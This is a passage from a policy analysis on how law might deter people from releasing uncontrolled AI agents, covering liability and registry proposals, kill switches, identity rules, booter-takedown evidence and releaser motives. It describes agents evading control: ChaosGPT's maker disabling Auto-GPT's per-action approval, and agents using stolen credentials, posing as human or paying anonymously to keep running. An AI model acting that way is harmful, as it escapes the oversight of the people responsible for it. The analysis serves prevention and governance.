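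A simpler solution would be to deny limited liability to anyone who gives up the means to stop their agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib say they would accept even unlimited liability for owners if experience showed it was needed.

A releaser might already be able to hide their identity behind an ordinary company. Many American states let people form a limited liability company without publicly naming its owners, and the US Treasury has exempted companies created in the United States from a federal requirement to report their owners. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise organisations partly governed by software. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithms from running companies because he expects criminals to benefit most. A public register of A-corp owners would not identify releasers who used an anonymous company instead.

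### Registering agents as property

Blycha and colleagues would register each agent as a "legal object" tied to one or more identified people or companies. Their proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), attaches machine-readable legal documents to the agent, and software checks each action against them. For example, if the documents limited an agent to payments of $5,000, the software could reject a payment of $6,000. The documents could also refer to the laws that apply to an action.

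Owning an AULA agent would not give the releaser limited liability, because the agent is not a company. But if a victim could not find the owner, or the owner was bankrupt, the victim would have no A-corp to sue instead.

AULA would also allow someone to withdraw an agent's authority, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch". The services used by the agent in the test case could then refuse to deal with it, if they took part in AULA. The agent could still keep running until its server time ran out, unless the company that rented out the server also took part.

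Blycha and colleagues warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could contribute to widespread economic instability. AULA is still a proposal, and they list people and systems outside it as one of its limits and testing it in practice as an open question.

### What governments require and propose

The European Union's binding disclosure rule does not reveal who is responsible for an AI agent. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Chan and colleagues point out that people may still not know which AI system it is. California has a narrower law against using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

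China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require companies to add hidden data to AI-generated files, including the name or code of the service provider. This data could lead investigators to a company, but someone running an open-weight model on a rented server could leave it out. China also requires people to give their real names for phone numbers and many online accounts. These rules are probably more useful for finding someone who released an agent, although China did not design them for AI agents.

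Singapore's most detailed proposal comes from researchers and is not law. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents have unique identifiers and expiring credentials that they cannot transfer. Expiry could be particularly useful against abandoned agents. If an owner had to renew an agent's credential every month, the agent would lose access to services that required one soon after the owner disappeared.

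No US federal law requires AI agents to carry identifiers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for the secure use of agents, covering tamper-proof logs and a continuously updated inventory of an organisation's agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to follow them.

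An inventory might help the small company in the test case notice an agent that did not belong on its systems, but it would not reveal who had released the agent. Another bill, Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act*, would create a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents and require agents to show websites that they had valid permission to act for someone. The bill is mainly meant to help consumers use agents on large online platforms.

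In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) asked the public how to identify agents, audit them and prevent anyone from later denying what an agent did. The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). But its proposed demonstration covers agents that businesses and other organisations use (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*, 2026), not agents that individuals abandon.

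| Rule or proposal | Binding? | Would it identify the releaser in the test case? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes | No, it reveals only that people are dealing with AI |
| China's labelling rules | Yes | Probably not, because they identify the service provider |
| China's real-name rules | Yes | Possibly, through a phone number or online account |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No, it is a bill | No |
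| AI AGENT Act | No, it is a bill | Only if the agent joined the registry |
| NIST's work on agent identity | No | No |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No | Only if services required the credentials |

### Why a reckless releaser would not register

Registration makes punishment more likely, so the people a registry most needs to identify have the strongest reason to avoid it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the releaser in the test case expects to gain $15,000 from the release and sees a 50 per cent chance of losing $200,000 if they register and a 5 per cent chance if they do not. The expected penalty is $100,000 with registration and $10,000 without it, so they release the agent without registering.

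A legislature could punish people for failing to register their agents, but this would not make the releaser of an unregistered agent easier to find. The offence would mainly help prosecutors after they had identified a releaser, because they could prove that the agent was unregistered without having to prove that the releaser knew it was dangerous.

Registration could still work if gatekeepers refused to deal with unidentified agents, because releasing one would then be less profitable. If the agent could no longer use the best-paying freelance websites, the releaser's expected gain might fall from $15,000 to $8,000. That is less than the $10,000 expected penalty without registration, so they would not release the agent.

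Refusing to do business with unidentified agents could also stop some of them sooner. An unidentified agent that earns $600 a month and spends $400 on servers can keep running. If it loses some customers and has to use a more expensive host that doesn't check identity, it might earn $450 and spend $600. It would then run out of money even if nobody found the person who released it.

Gatekeepers may not want to turn away business. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect some companies to avoid checking agents' credentials so they can't be blamed for what they knew. They would require businesses to verify credentials, and they suggest making those that don't share liability for the damage. Chan and colleagues would instead let unidentified agents keep using services, but with restrictions such as a limit on the number of requests.

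Even strict rules would leave gaps. Qu and colleagues list services that already accept cryptocurrency for access to AI models and computing power, and an agent may need only a few such services to keep running. Customer checks by server hosts would make this harder. An agent could also pretend to be human or use a stolen identifier, as the agent in the test case used a stolen password.

Chan and colleagues cite the spread of HTTPS, which secures connections to websites, as an encouraging example. It spread without a central authority requiring it, helped by browser warnings about sites that lacked it and by Let's Encrypt, a service that made certificates easy to get. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for people who run their own agents. However, a Let's Encrypt certificate shows that someone controls a web address without identifying that person. An agent ID that was as easy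 to get would help websites recognise the same agent again but might not lead to the person who released it.

### What drones and SIM cards suggest

Drones are a useful comparison because they also operate away from the people responsible for them. Under the US Remote ID rule, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has fully enforced since March 2024, most registered drones must broadcast an identifier, their location, and the location of the operator or the take-off point. A nearby phone can receive the signal, and the authorities can match the identifier to a registration record. Drones without the equipment can generally fly only in FAA-approved areas.

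The US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that the state and local police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in investigations. The FAA was working on a way to give them access to registration details. Agent identifiers could have the same problem if police did not know whom to ask about them, or if each company had its own procedure.

It is unclear whether Remote ID has reduced reckless flying. Even if it has, the result might not apply to AI agents. Manufacturers build Remote ID into most new drones, so a careless pilot complies without doing anything. An agent that someone assembles from an open-weight model is more like a home-made drone, because its maker has to choose to add an identifier. A drone pilot is also usually close to the drone, while an agent's releaser could be on another continent.

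SIM cards are a closer comparison because they are cheap and easy to pass on. More than 150 countries require people to register prepaid cards, often to help the police trace criminals. Mexico introduced such a rule in 2009 and abandoned it about three years later, after it failed to reduce crimes such as phone extortion. The GSMA, a trade association for mobile operators, reported in 2016 that there was no empirical evidence that compulsory registration reduced crime. The association has a reason to be sceptical because its members have to pay for registration, and a lack of evidence does not prove that registration has no effect.

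The Philippines, whose lack of a computer-crime law had protected Onel de Guzman, passed a SIM registration law in 2022, partly to stop text-message scams. Scams continued, and careless identity checks made the law easy to evade. At a Senate hearing the following year, investigators said they had registered a card using a picture of a monkey.

These examples suggest that a registry of AI agents would mostly identify law-abiding and careless people. That could still be worthwhile, because many worm authors were careless. A determined releaser could use a false or borrowed identity, but buying one would add expense and, if the seller might inform on them, risk.

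### Privacy and anonymous speech

An agent ID could reveal a great deal about an innocent person. Someone's AI assistant might visit the websites of a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer and a political party. If all three recorded the same ID, they could combine their records to learn about the assistant's owner, much as advertisers use cookies to track people across the web. Chan and colleagues also warn that criminals could steal a database linking IDs to users, and that governments could force companies to hand it over.

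Careful design could reduce these risks. South and colleagues suggest credentials that disclose only the facts a service needs, such as whether an agent has permission to spend $200. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib compare their registry to a credit card system, in which a shop can check that a card is valid but only the bank knows who holds it unless a court orders disclosure. A drone's broadcast similarly contains an identifier but not the owner's name. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Remote ID rule against a privacy challenge, partly because people fly drones in public airspace. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that reads its owner's medical records.

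The requirement could also affect people who don't use agents. If websites demanded identifiers only from AI, an agent could avoid the rule by claiming to be a person, so websites might start asking everyone to prove that they are human. South and colleagues mention Australia's social media age limit, which platforms may enforce with identity documents or face scans. A similar check on every website would be a large burden on the public for the sake of catching a few releasers.

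American law protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Someone might use an agent to publish evidence of an employer's safety violations without giving their name. A law that required people to identify themselves before their agents could post anything would threaten that person's anonymity, and a court might strike it down.

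Chan and colleagues recommend requiring IDs mainly where agents can have large effects, such as when they make large payments or contact people. Payments are the better place to start, because a rule for payments would leave alone most of the speech that a rule for contacting people would cover. The payment threshold would have to be low to affect the releaser in the test case, whose agent might pay only a few hundred dollars a month for its server.

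## Does the threat of punishment reduce computer crime?

The threat of punishment seems to reduce some computer crime, but usually by less than half and often for only a few weeks. Most of the evidence comes from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Nobody has measured whether the law deters people from releasing AI agents, so the best guide is how people respond to the risk of punishment for other crimes.

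### Certainty matters more than severity

Tyler (2024) reviews the research and ranks the certainty of punishment as the most important influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin also put certainty ahead of severity in a 2013 review, which the National Institute of Justice summarises for policymakers in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). The institute says that even a very severe penalty does little to deter offenders who think the police probably won't catch them.

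In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin argues that people respond mainly to the chance of being caught, rather than to the severity of the punishment. For someone thinking of releasing an agent, the chance that investigators will identify them should therefore matter more than the length of the sentence.

Two American studies show that longer sentences can do little to reduce crime. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18 and come under the adult courts, but the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that the odds of offending fell by only about 2 per cent at that age. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third conviction could mean 25 years to life in prison. Police arrested people with two strikes about 17 to 20 per cent less often than similar people with one, a small reduction for such a large increase in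 punishment.

Durlauf and Nagin report that more police are consistently associated with less crime. They tentatively suggest that governments could reduce crime at no extra cost by shifting money from long sentences to policing. This is hard to apply to computer crime, because someone renting a server sees no equivalent of a police officer standing outside a shop.

The evidence on whether faster punishment deters crime is mixed. A programme in Hawaii gave people on probation a short jail stay almost immediately after each violation. In a randomised trial, they were less than half as likely to be arrested for a new crime as people on ordinary probation. A later trial in four other states found little difference.

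Exploring the Problem Space (2022), a blog that excerpts Nagin's review, quotes his finding that novices rate their risk of being caught higher than experienced offenders rate theirs. People who get away with a crime lower their estimate of the risk. Most people who release an agent will be doing it for the first time, so they may be easier to deter than experienced hackers.

### When countries joined the Budapest Convention

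The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001, requires member countries to outlaw hacking and help with each other's investigations. In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, Hui, Kim and Wang (2017) tested whether the convention reduced denial-of-service attacks by comparing attacks on 106 countries over 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Twenty-three of them had signed the convention, 12 with reservations, which let a country opt out of certain duties.

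The researchers could count attacks without relying on victims' reports. Attackers often put false return addresses on their traffic, so the victim's computer sends its replies to those addresses. Some of these replies reach unused parts of the internet that researchers monitor (Wang, Miller and Deng, 2020, *Driving Cybersecurity Policy Insights from Information on the Internet*).

Enforcing the convention reduced attacks by 11.8 per cent on average. According to Hui's university, HKUST (2017), attacks fell by as much as 68.7 per cent in countries that enforced it without reservations. Attacks did not fall in countries with reservations. One reservation that mattered concerned preserving computer data for investigators abroad, which suggests that attackers cared whether countries would cooperate to trace them.

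But attacks on countries outside the convention increased, which makes the benefit harder to measure. Suppose two countries each suffer 100 attacks a day. If one joins the convention and attackers move six of their daily attacks to the other, the countries then suffer 94 and 106 attacks, a gap of 12, although the total is the same. Hui and colleagues used data on the connections between countries' networks to study this movement, but some of the apparent deterrence may still be displacement. Governments also choose when to join, and one that joins may be improving its policing or computer security at the same time.

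In an earlier study, *Cyber Attacks*, Wang and Kim (2009) looked at where attacks came from instead of whom they hit. Using data from 62 countries, they estimated that joining the convention reduced attacks originating in a country by about 16 to 25 per cent. But attackers often work through hijacked computers abroad, so the apparent origin may not be where the attacker lives.

National enforcement may also have shifted where attacks come from. In *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, Png, Wang and Wang linked attacks to enforcement against hackers, which they identified from news reports of prosecutions and convictions. According to Wang and colleagues, this work found limited evidence of deterrence within a country, but compelling evidence that more attacks came from overseas as American enforcement became stronger.

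The convention may also have changed how hard people attacked. In countries that joined, fewer computers came under attack, but the peak traffic aimed at each victim increased. One explanation is a failure of what economists call marginal deterrence. If a small crime already risks a serious penalty, an offender has less reason to avoid a bigger crime. Another is that minor attackers gave up, which would raise the average even if nobody attacked harder. *Marginal deterrence in the enforcement of law* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2013) shows that requiring stronger proof for a conviction could improve marginal deterrence, but would also increase the number of offences.

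A law against releasing agents could have the same problem. If releasing a clumsy shopping agent carried the same sentence as releasing a skilled hacking agent, the law would give people no reason to choose the less dangerous one.

Hui and colleagues also collected posts from hacker forums. Some members asked about the law before acting, but their views of the risk varied widely. One guessed that the authorities would come for 10 to 20 per cent of American hackers and 40 to 50 per cent of European ones. Another wrote that "no one ever gets caught so it doesn't matter." The researchers chose these posts as illustrations, so the posts don't show which opinion was more common.

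### Arrests, sentences and takedowns

A booter is a website that carries out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, often $10 to $20 a month. Its customers need almost no technical skill, and police believe many are minors. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues examined how police action affected this market. They used decoy servers to count weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, then compared the counts with those expected from the long-term trend and the time of year. They matched five large drops to events.

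| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a teenager involved in the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences one of Mirai's authors, among other events (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
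| The FBI announces three arrests and the seizure of 15 booter web addresses (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues conclude that sentencing has no consistent effect. Attacks fell by 40 per cent after the Mirai sentencing, but other events may have disrupted the booter market at the same time. Attacks did not drop significantly when other booter operators were sentenced in the same period, including the young man who ran Titaniumstresser.

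Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell below the predicted level, then for events that might explain them. With many events and noisy data, some matches could be coincidences. The differences between countries are better evidence that police action had an effect. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

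The two longest reductions followed events that made booters harder to find. HackForums closed its booter section after its owner spoke to an FBI agent by phone, and no court punished the customers who used it. The reductions may therefore have happened because customers couldn't find booters, rather than because they feared prison.

Police tried a much larger operation four years later. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. American authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. A second wave in May 2023 took down 13 more addresses. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues helped the police monitor the booters and then studied the results in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025).

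The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by an estimated 20 to 40 per cent, for at most about six weeks. The second had no statistically significant effect. More than half the booters in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all those in the second came back, typically within two. The two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks booters reported, survived both waves.

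Even the first wave's effect may be smaller than it looks, because attacks sometimes fall around Christmas anyway. For comparison, Vu and colleagues estimated the change at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The table converts their estimates to percentages. The first three rows cover the type of attack most closely associated with booters.

| Source of attack counts | After the December 2022 takedown | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
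|---|---|---|
| HOPSCOTCH decoy servers | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, a security company | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own counts | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In two of the four datasets, the change was almost the same with and without a takedown. Vu and colleagues still think the takedown had an effect, because all four datasets show a significant fall in 2022, when NETSCOUT's counts reached their lowest level. They accept that their estimate is an upper bound.

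The operation did have some longer-lasting effects. Twenty-three of the 48 booters in the first wave never returned, and those that returned under new web addresses attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. One operator wrote that his income was "risky and unsustainable". Forum members seemed more worried about arrest than five years earlier, and fewer claimed that booters were legal. Attacks recovered anyway, perhaps because customers moved to new services.

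### Advertisements, warnings and virus writers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google advertisements telling people in the UK who searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, that the attacks were illegal. Attacks had been increasing in both Britain and the United States in 2017. During the campaign, they kept increasing in the United States but levelled off in Britain, where they began to rise again a few months after the campaign ended.

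The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, so it was very good value if it caused the difference. But it was one campaign in one country, and it began at almost the same time as the sentencing of the British teenager involved in vDOS. The sentencing might explain a few weeks of the difference, but probably not six months. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

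Many people in the booter community believed that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements worked by contradicting that belief, rather than by making people recalculate their risk of prison. The advertisements seem to have put off new customers more than existing ones.

The NCA also set up fake booters before the 2022 takedown. People who tried to register saw a warning from the police. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but most had few visitors after about a week, once word spread that they were fake.

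In two experiments published in 2014, the criminologist David Maimon and his colleagues set up hundreds of computers for intruders to break into and randomly chose which ones would display a legal warning once someone got in. They recorded 1,058 intrusions in the first experiment and 3,768 in the second. The warning made intruders' visits shorter, but it did not make them leave immediately or come back less often. Because the warnings were assigned at random, the difference in length is unlikely to come from one group of computers attracting more cautious hackers.

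This result is of limited use for preventing releases, because a nervous intruder can log out early, but someone who has released an agent can't call it back.

Virus writers may have been harder to discourage. The security researcher Sarah Gordon interviewed and surveyed them during the 1990s and found that many lost interest as they grew older. By 2000, she saw little sign that new laws and well-publicised prosecutions had reduced virus writing. Her evidence is weaker than Maimon's because people who had quit out of fear may have been less likely to answer her questions, and because very few virus writers had yet been prosecuted.

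### How often does a computer crime lead to an arrest?

The best-known estimate, made in 2018 by the American think tank Third Way, is that about 0.3 per cent of reported computer crimes in the United States led to an arrest. Third Way put the figure nearer 0.05 per cent after allowing for unreported crimes. These estimates are now old, and the counts of crimes and arrests behind them were uncertain.

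British figures suggest that the prosecution rate is still very low. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which samples the public's experience of crime, has found roughly a million computer misuse offences a year in the 2020s. Prosecutors typically bring fewer than 100 cases a year in which the main charge is under the Computer Misuse Act, or less than one for every 10,000 offences.

This understates the risk in some ways, because prosecutors charge some hackers with fraud instead and police arrest some people who are never prosecuted. But it also overstates the risk, because the survey leaves out attacks on businesses and many victims never realise that someone has broken into their computer. A reasonable estimate is that well under 1 per cent of computer crimes lead to an arrest, but it is unclear from the data whether the figure is closer to 0.3 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

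An offender's chance of being caught can be much higher than the arrest rate per attack. The man who ran Titaniumstresser personally carried out 594 attacks before police caught him. His one arrest gives a rate of less than 0.2 per cent per attack, even though the only person responsible was caught and sent to a young offenders' institution.

### Why longer sentences add little

A low arrest rate makes even a long sentence a weak threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that the releaser in the test case would pay $100,000 to avoid a year in prison and discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. If the sentence began immediately, five years would be worth

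$100,000 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴) ≈ $417,000.

Ten years would be worth about $676,000, only 62 per cent more, because later years count for less. Even an endless sentence would be worth only $1.1 million. The table multiplies these amounts by the chance of punishment.

| Sentence | 0.3% chance | 0.6% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | $1,250 | $2,500 | $20,800 |
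| Ten years | $2,030 | $4,060 | $33,800 |
| Endless | $3,300 | $6,600 | $55,000 |

The releaser expects to gain $15,000. No sentence is long enough to deter them if the chance of punishment is 0.3 per cent, but five years is enough if the chance is 5 per cent. Doubling the chance of punishment also deters more than doubling a five-year sentence, although the simple formula in the first section gave certainty and severity equal weight.

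A releaser who believed the forum member's guess of at least 10 per cent would put the expected penalty of a five-year sentence at more than $41,000 and give up the idea. News of an arrest might therefore deter more people than news of a longer maximum sentence.

### An act that someone may commit only once

A person who commits many crimes has many chances to get caught. If each attack carries a separate 0.3 per cent chance of arrest, someone who carries out 594 attacks has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.997⁵⁹⁴) of being arrested at some point. Someone who releases only one agent takes that risk once.

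The agent might take many more risks on its releaser's behalf. If it broke into 100 companies and each break-in gave investigators an independent 0.3 per cent chance of finding the releaser, the total chance would be 26 per cent. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. If all the trails end at the same server, rented under a false name, investigators may learn nothing from the later break-ins that they did not learn from the first.

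The effectiveness of takedowns depends even more on the crime being repeated. A booter needs to attract paying customers every month, so it loses business when police seize its web address or a forum bans its advertisements. The releaser in the test case has no customers to lose and needs to find a server only once. Closing a shop that sold ready-made uncontrolled agents might have a similar effect to closing a booter, but it would do little to stop people who assemble their own.

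The results on international cooperation are more relevant, because a releaser can also rent a server in a country that won't help foreign investigators. The police advertisements may be useful too, since people who release agents could know as little about the law as booter customers did. A website that offers open-weight models could show a similar warning. But the advertisements could truthfully say that using a booter was a crime, whereas releasing an agent to earn money is probably not a crime under the CFAA, so American police could not say the same until Congress changed the law.

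It would also be hard to tell whether such a law worked. Researchers can detect a 20 per cent fall in booter attacks because they count tens of thousands of them a week. If people released an average of four dangerous agents a year and the law had no effect, about 24 per cent of years would still have two or fewer releases by chance.

Reducing the number of releases may also not be enough if a single release can cause a disaster. Suppose ten people each consider releasing an extremely dangerous agent. If the law has a one-in-three chance of deterring each of them, independently of the others, at least one will almost certainly go ahead. One in three is roughly the effect of the FBI's 2018 operation on booter attacks. Even if the chance of deterring each person is 90 per cent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. For less dangerous agents, like the one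 that cost a small company $30,000, deterring a third of the releasers would still prevent about a third of the damage.

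## Can law deter people who welcome the consequences?

Punishment can deter people who release an agent for attention or out of curiosity, if they care more about staying out of prison. It has much less effect on someone who hopes the agent will do damage, because the damage is part of what they want. The law can still help stop such a person, but mainly by letting the police act early or by making the release likely to fail.

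### Four kinds of releaser

Motives matter here only because they change how a person responds to the threat of punishment.

- A provocateur wants attention. An agent that merely looks dangerous may be enough, and a prosecution could bring a larger audience.
- An experimenter wants to see what the agent will do and thinks the risk is small. A penalty for damage means little to someone who does not expect any.
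- An ideologue wants AI agents to exist beyond human control, and may accept some damage as the price.
- A destroyer wants the damage.

One person can fit several of these descriptions. Someone who sincerely believes that machines should be free may also enjoy being interviewed about it.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous person set up ChaosGPT, an agent whose goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, according to Futurism. It was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model work through a task in steps. It used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Auto-GPT normally required its user to approve each action, but ChaosGPT's maker switched on a "continuous mode" that removed this requirement.

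The agent searched Google for nuclear weapons and saved notes on what it found. It also asked another AI agent for help, but that agent refused. It posted threats on Twitter. It obtained no weapons and hurt nobody. A video of its efforts, posted on 5 April, drew more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

Twitter suspended the agent's account later that month. No prosecutor has publicly charged the agent's maker, and it is hard to say what the charge would have been. Reading about nuclear weapons is legal, and a person is generally guilty of attempting a crime only if they take a serious step towards committing it.

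ChaosGPT was not an uncontrolled agent, because its maker could close the program and OpenAI could cancel the account. A provocateur who ran an open-weight model on a rented server and threw away the password could not close the program, and the model's developer would have no account to cancel. The open-weight models of 2026 are also far more capable than GPT-3.5.

ChaosGPT's maker wanted an audience for the project but stayed anonymous, perhaps because they liked privacy or because they feared trouble. The threat of prosecution might well deter someone who wants attention but fears trouble.

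### When the harm counts as a benefit

In the basic model, a person refrains from releasing an agent when the expected penalty, p × S, exceeds the benefit, B. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Chenoweth, 2012) adapts this kind of model to terrorism. It counts fame and progress towards the movement's goals as benefits, and adds the expected rewards for abstaining.

A releaser who welcomes the consequences may also enjoy the publicity of a trial, which comes only with being caught. Let V be the value of that publicity, H the value the releaser places on the harm, s the chance that the agent causes it, and R the expected reward for abstaining. The person refrains when

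p × (S − V) + R > B + s × H.

The table applies this to three people, using invented figures. Each sees a 5 per cent chance of punishment and gets no reward for abstaining. As in the previous section, five years in prison is as bad as losing $417,000, and ten years as bad as losing $676,000.

| Releaser | Expected gain from the release | Expected penalty, five years | Expected penalty, ten years | Effect of the longer sentence |
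|---|---|---|---|---|
| An experimenter who would pay $25,000 to see the result | $25,000 | $20,800 | $33,800 | Deters |
| A destroyer who values the harm at $5 million and sees a 10% chance of causing it | $500,000 | $20,800 | $33,800 | None |
| A provocateur who values a trial at $300,000 if the sentence is five years and $700,000 if it is ten | $4,000 | $5,850 | −$1,200 | Attracts |

The provocateur does not release the agent when the sentence is five years. A ten-year sentence would make the case national news, and they expect the publicity to be worth slightly more to them than the lost decade, so they release it. If the publicity had grown only in proportion to the sentence, they would still have refrained.

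The law also fails to deter the destroyer, but for a different reason. A ten-year sentence would deter this person only if the chance of punishment were above 74 per cent ($500,000 ÷ $676,000). If the plan is to kill everyone or bring down the government, the threat is even weaker, because nobody will carry out the sentence if the plan succeeds.

The reward for abstaining could matter most to the experimenter. Suppose a university offered a sealed network for safely running the same experiment, and the experimenter valued access at $5,000. Together with the five-year sentence, that comes to $25,800, which is enough to deter the release without doubling the sentence.

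### Are curious and ideological people beyond deterrence?

Qu and colleagues do not test their claim that legal risk may not deter people who act from curiosity, ideology or malice. They also group together people who should respond very differently to that risk.

A person who releases an agent remains responsible for releasing it, even after losing interest in it or control over it. Part of the argument is that deterrence depends on an identifiable owner who remains accountable, and that an agent may keep running without one. This weakens deterrence only if it makes the person who released the agent harder to identify.

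Qu and colleagues also point to the low cost of deployment, which matters mainly because it lets more people release an agent. It has little effect on whether the law deters a given experimenter. If renting a server becomes $500 cheaper, the experimenter's gain rises by $500, which is small beside an expected penalty of $20,800.

Qu and colleagues compare open-ended releases of agents to the early days of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and GNU, a free operating system. These projects show that people will build ambitious things without expecting a profit, but since all three were lawful, they aren't evidence that such people ignore the law. Bitcoin's creator used a pseudonym, while Tim Berners-Lee and Richard Stallman started the Web and GNU under their own names.

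People who want money may be easier to deter for another reason. Qu and colleagues describe agents that share a wallet with their developer, or pay the developer a kind of tax on their surplus, and expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent ones. Investigators can trace such payments and courts can seize them, whereas an ideologue who gives the agent its own wallet and takes nothing from it leaves no payments to trace or seize.

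The claim is most convincing for committed ideologues and for destroyers. Experimenters often care about legal risk. Robert Morris released his worm from MIT to hide where it came from, which suggests he cared about the consequences for himself. The British advertisements about booters seem to have discouraged people who had thought the attacks were more or less legal. An experimenter may not know that a release is dangerous or illegal, and correcting that mistake is much easier than changing an ideologue's mind.

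### Hacktivists

Hacktivists, who break into computers or disable websites for a political cause, resemble provocateurs and ideologues more closely than ordinary computer criminals do. In December 2010, supporters of Anonymous, a loose hacktivist network, flooded PayPal's website after the company stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks. The FBI arrested more than a dozen people the following July. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Anonymous and a related group, Lulz Security (LulzSec), said in response that they would continue.

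British police described the short-lived LulzSec campaign as more about promoting the group's own crimes than profit, according to Dark Reading's *LulzSec Hackers Get Prison Time in U.K. For Cyberattacks*. One of the group's leaders, known as Sabu, secretly began helping the FBI after his arrest in 2011. An FBI official later said that the arrests of LulzSec members had "huge deterrent effects" on Anonymous, partly because hacktivists no longer trusted one another, according to Softpedia (2013). The FBI had an interest in saying so, but distrust is a plausible explanation, since people cannot easily plan a crime together if any of them might be an informant.

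Hacktivists claimed responsibility for 35 significant attacks in 2015 but only two in 2018, according to IBM figures reported by The Washington Times (2019). IBM counted at least 62 arrests since 2011 and thought they might have contributed to the decline. But it also pointed to arguments within Anonymous during the 2016 American election and to impostors who used the group's name, according to SecurityWeek.

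The timing makes it hard to credit long prison sentences for the decline in hacktivism. In an article for IBM, Singleton (2019) notes that some security practitioners thought the ten-year sentence given to a man who attacked Boston Children's Hospital in 2014 could deter others. But a judge imposed that sentence in January 2019, after the decline. Hacktivism has also revived since 2022, when supporters of Russia and Ukraine began attacking websites in large numbers. Many of them live in countries whose governments have little wish to prosecute them.

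The hospital attacker, Martin Gottesfeld, shows that one person can both fear punishment and use it. He was protesting against the hospital's treatment of a teenager in a custody dispute. When the FBI closed in, he and his wife fled by boat, and a cruise ship rescued them near Cuba. He later published an article from jail admitting the attack and explaining why he had done it, and the prosecution gave him a larger audience.

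### The Earth Liberation Front

The Earth Liberation Front was a network of environmental activists who burned down buildings, including part of a ski resort in Colorado in 1998. It had no formal membership, and its cells kept their identities secret. Investigators broke up one large cell after a member agreed to record conversations with his old friends. Arrests began in December 2005, and in 2007 a federal court in Oregon sentenced ten people to prison terms of about 3 to 13 years.

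*Counterterrorism and Radical Eco-Groups* (Carson, 2014) tested whether tougher laws deterred such groups. Carson used a statistical model of 1,068 illegal incidents carried out in the name of animals or the environment to estimate how the risk of another incident changed after each of four federal laws. The result was clearest for the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006. After it passed, the risk of another incident fell by 47 per cent overall and by 52 per cent for incidents concerning only animals.

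Two of the other laws had no significant effect. After a 1988 ban on tree spiking (driving metal into trees to damage loggers' saws), the overall risk of an incident fell by 11 per cent. But the risk of some types of incident rose, including those that caused damage and those Carson classed as terrorism, so some activists may have changed their methods.

The 2006 result is weaker evidence that a law can deter ideologues than it looks, because the Act followed other prosecutions. Arrests of Earth Liberation Front members had begun less than a year earlier, and a jury had convicted several prominent animal-rights activists in March 2006. The fall may have happened as much because of these cases, or because some of the most active people were in custody, as because of the new law.

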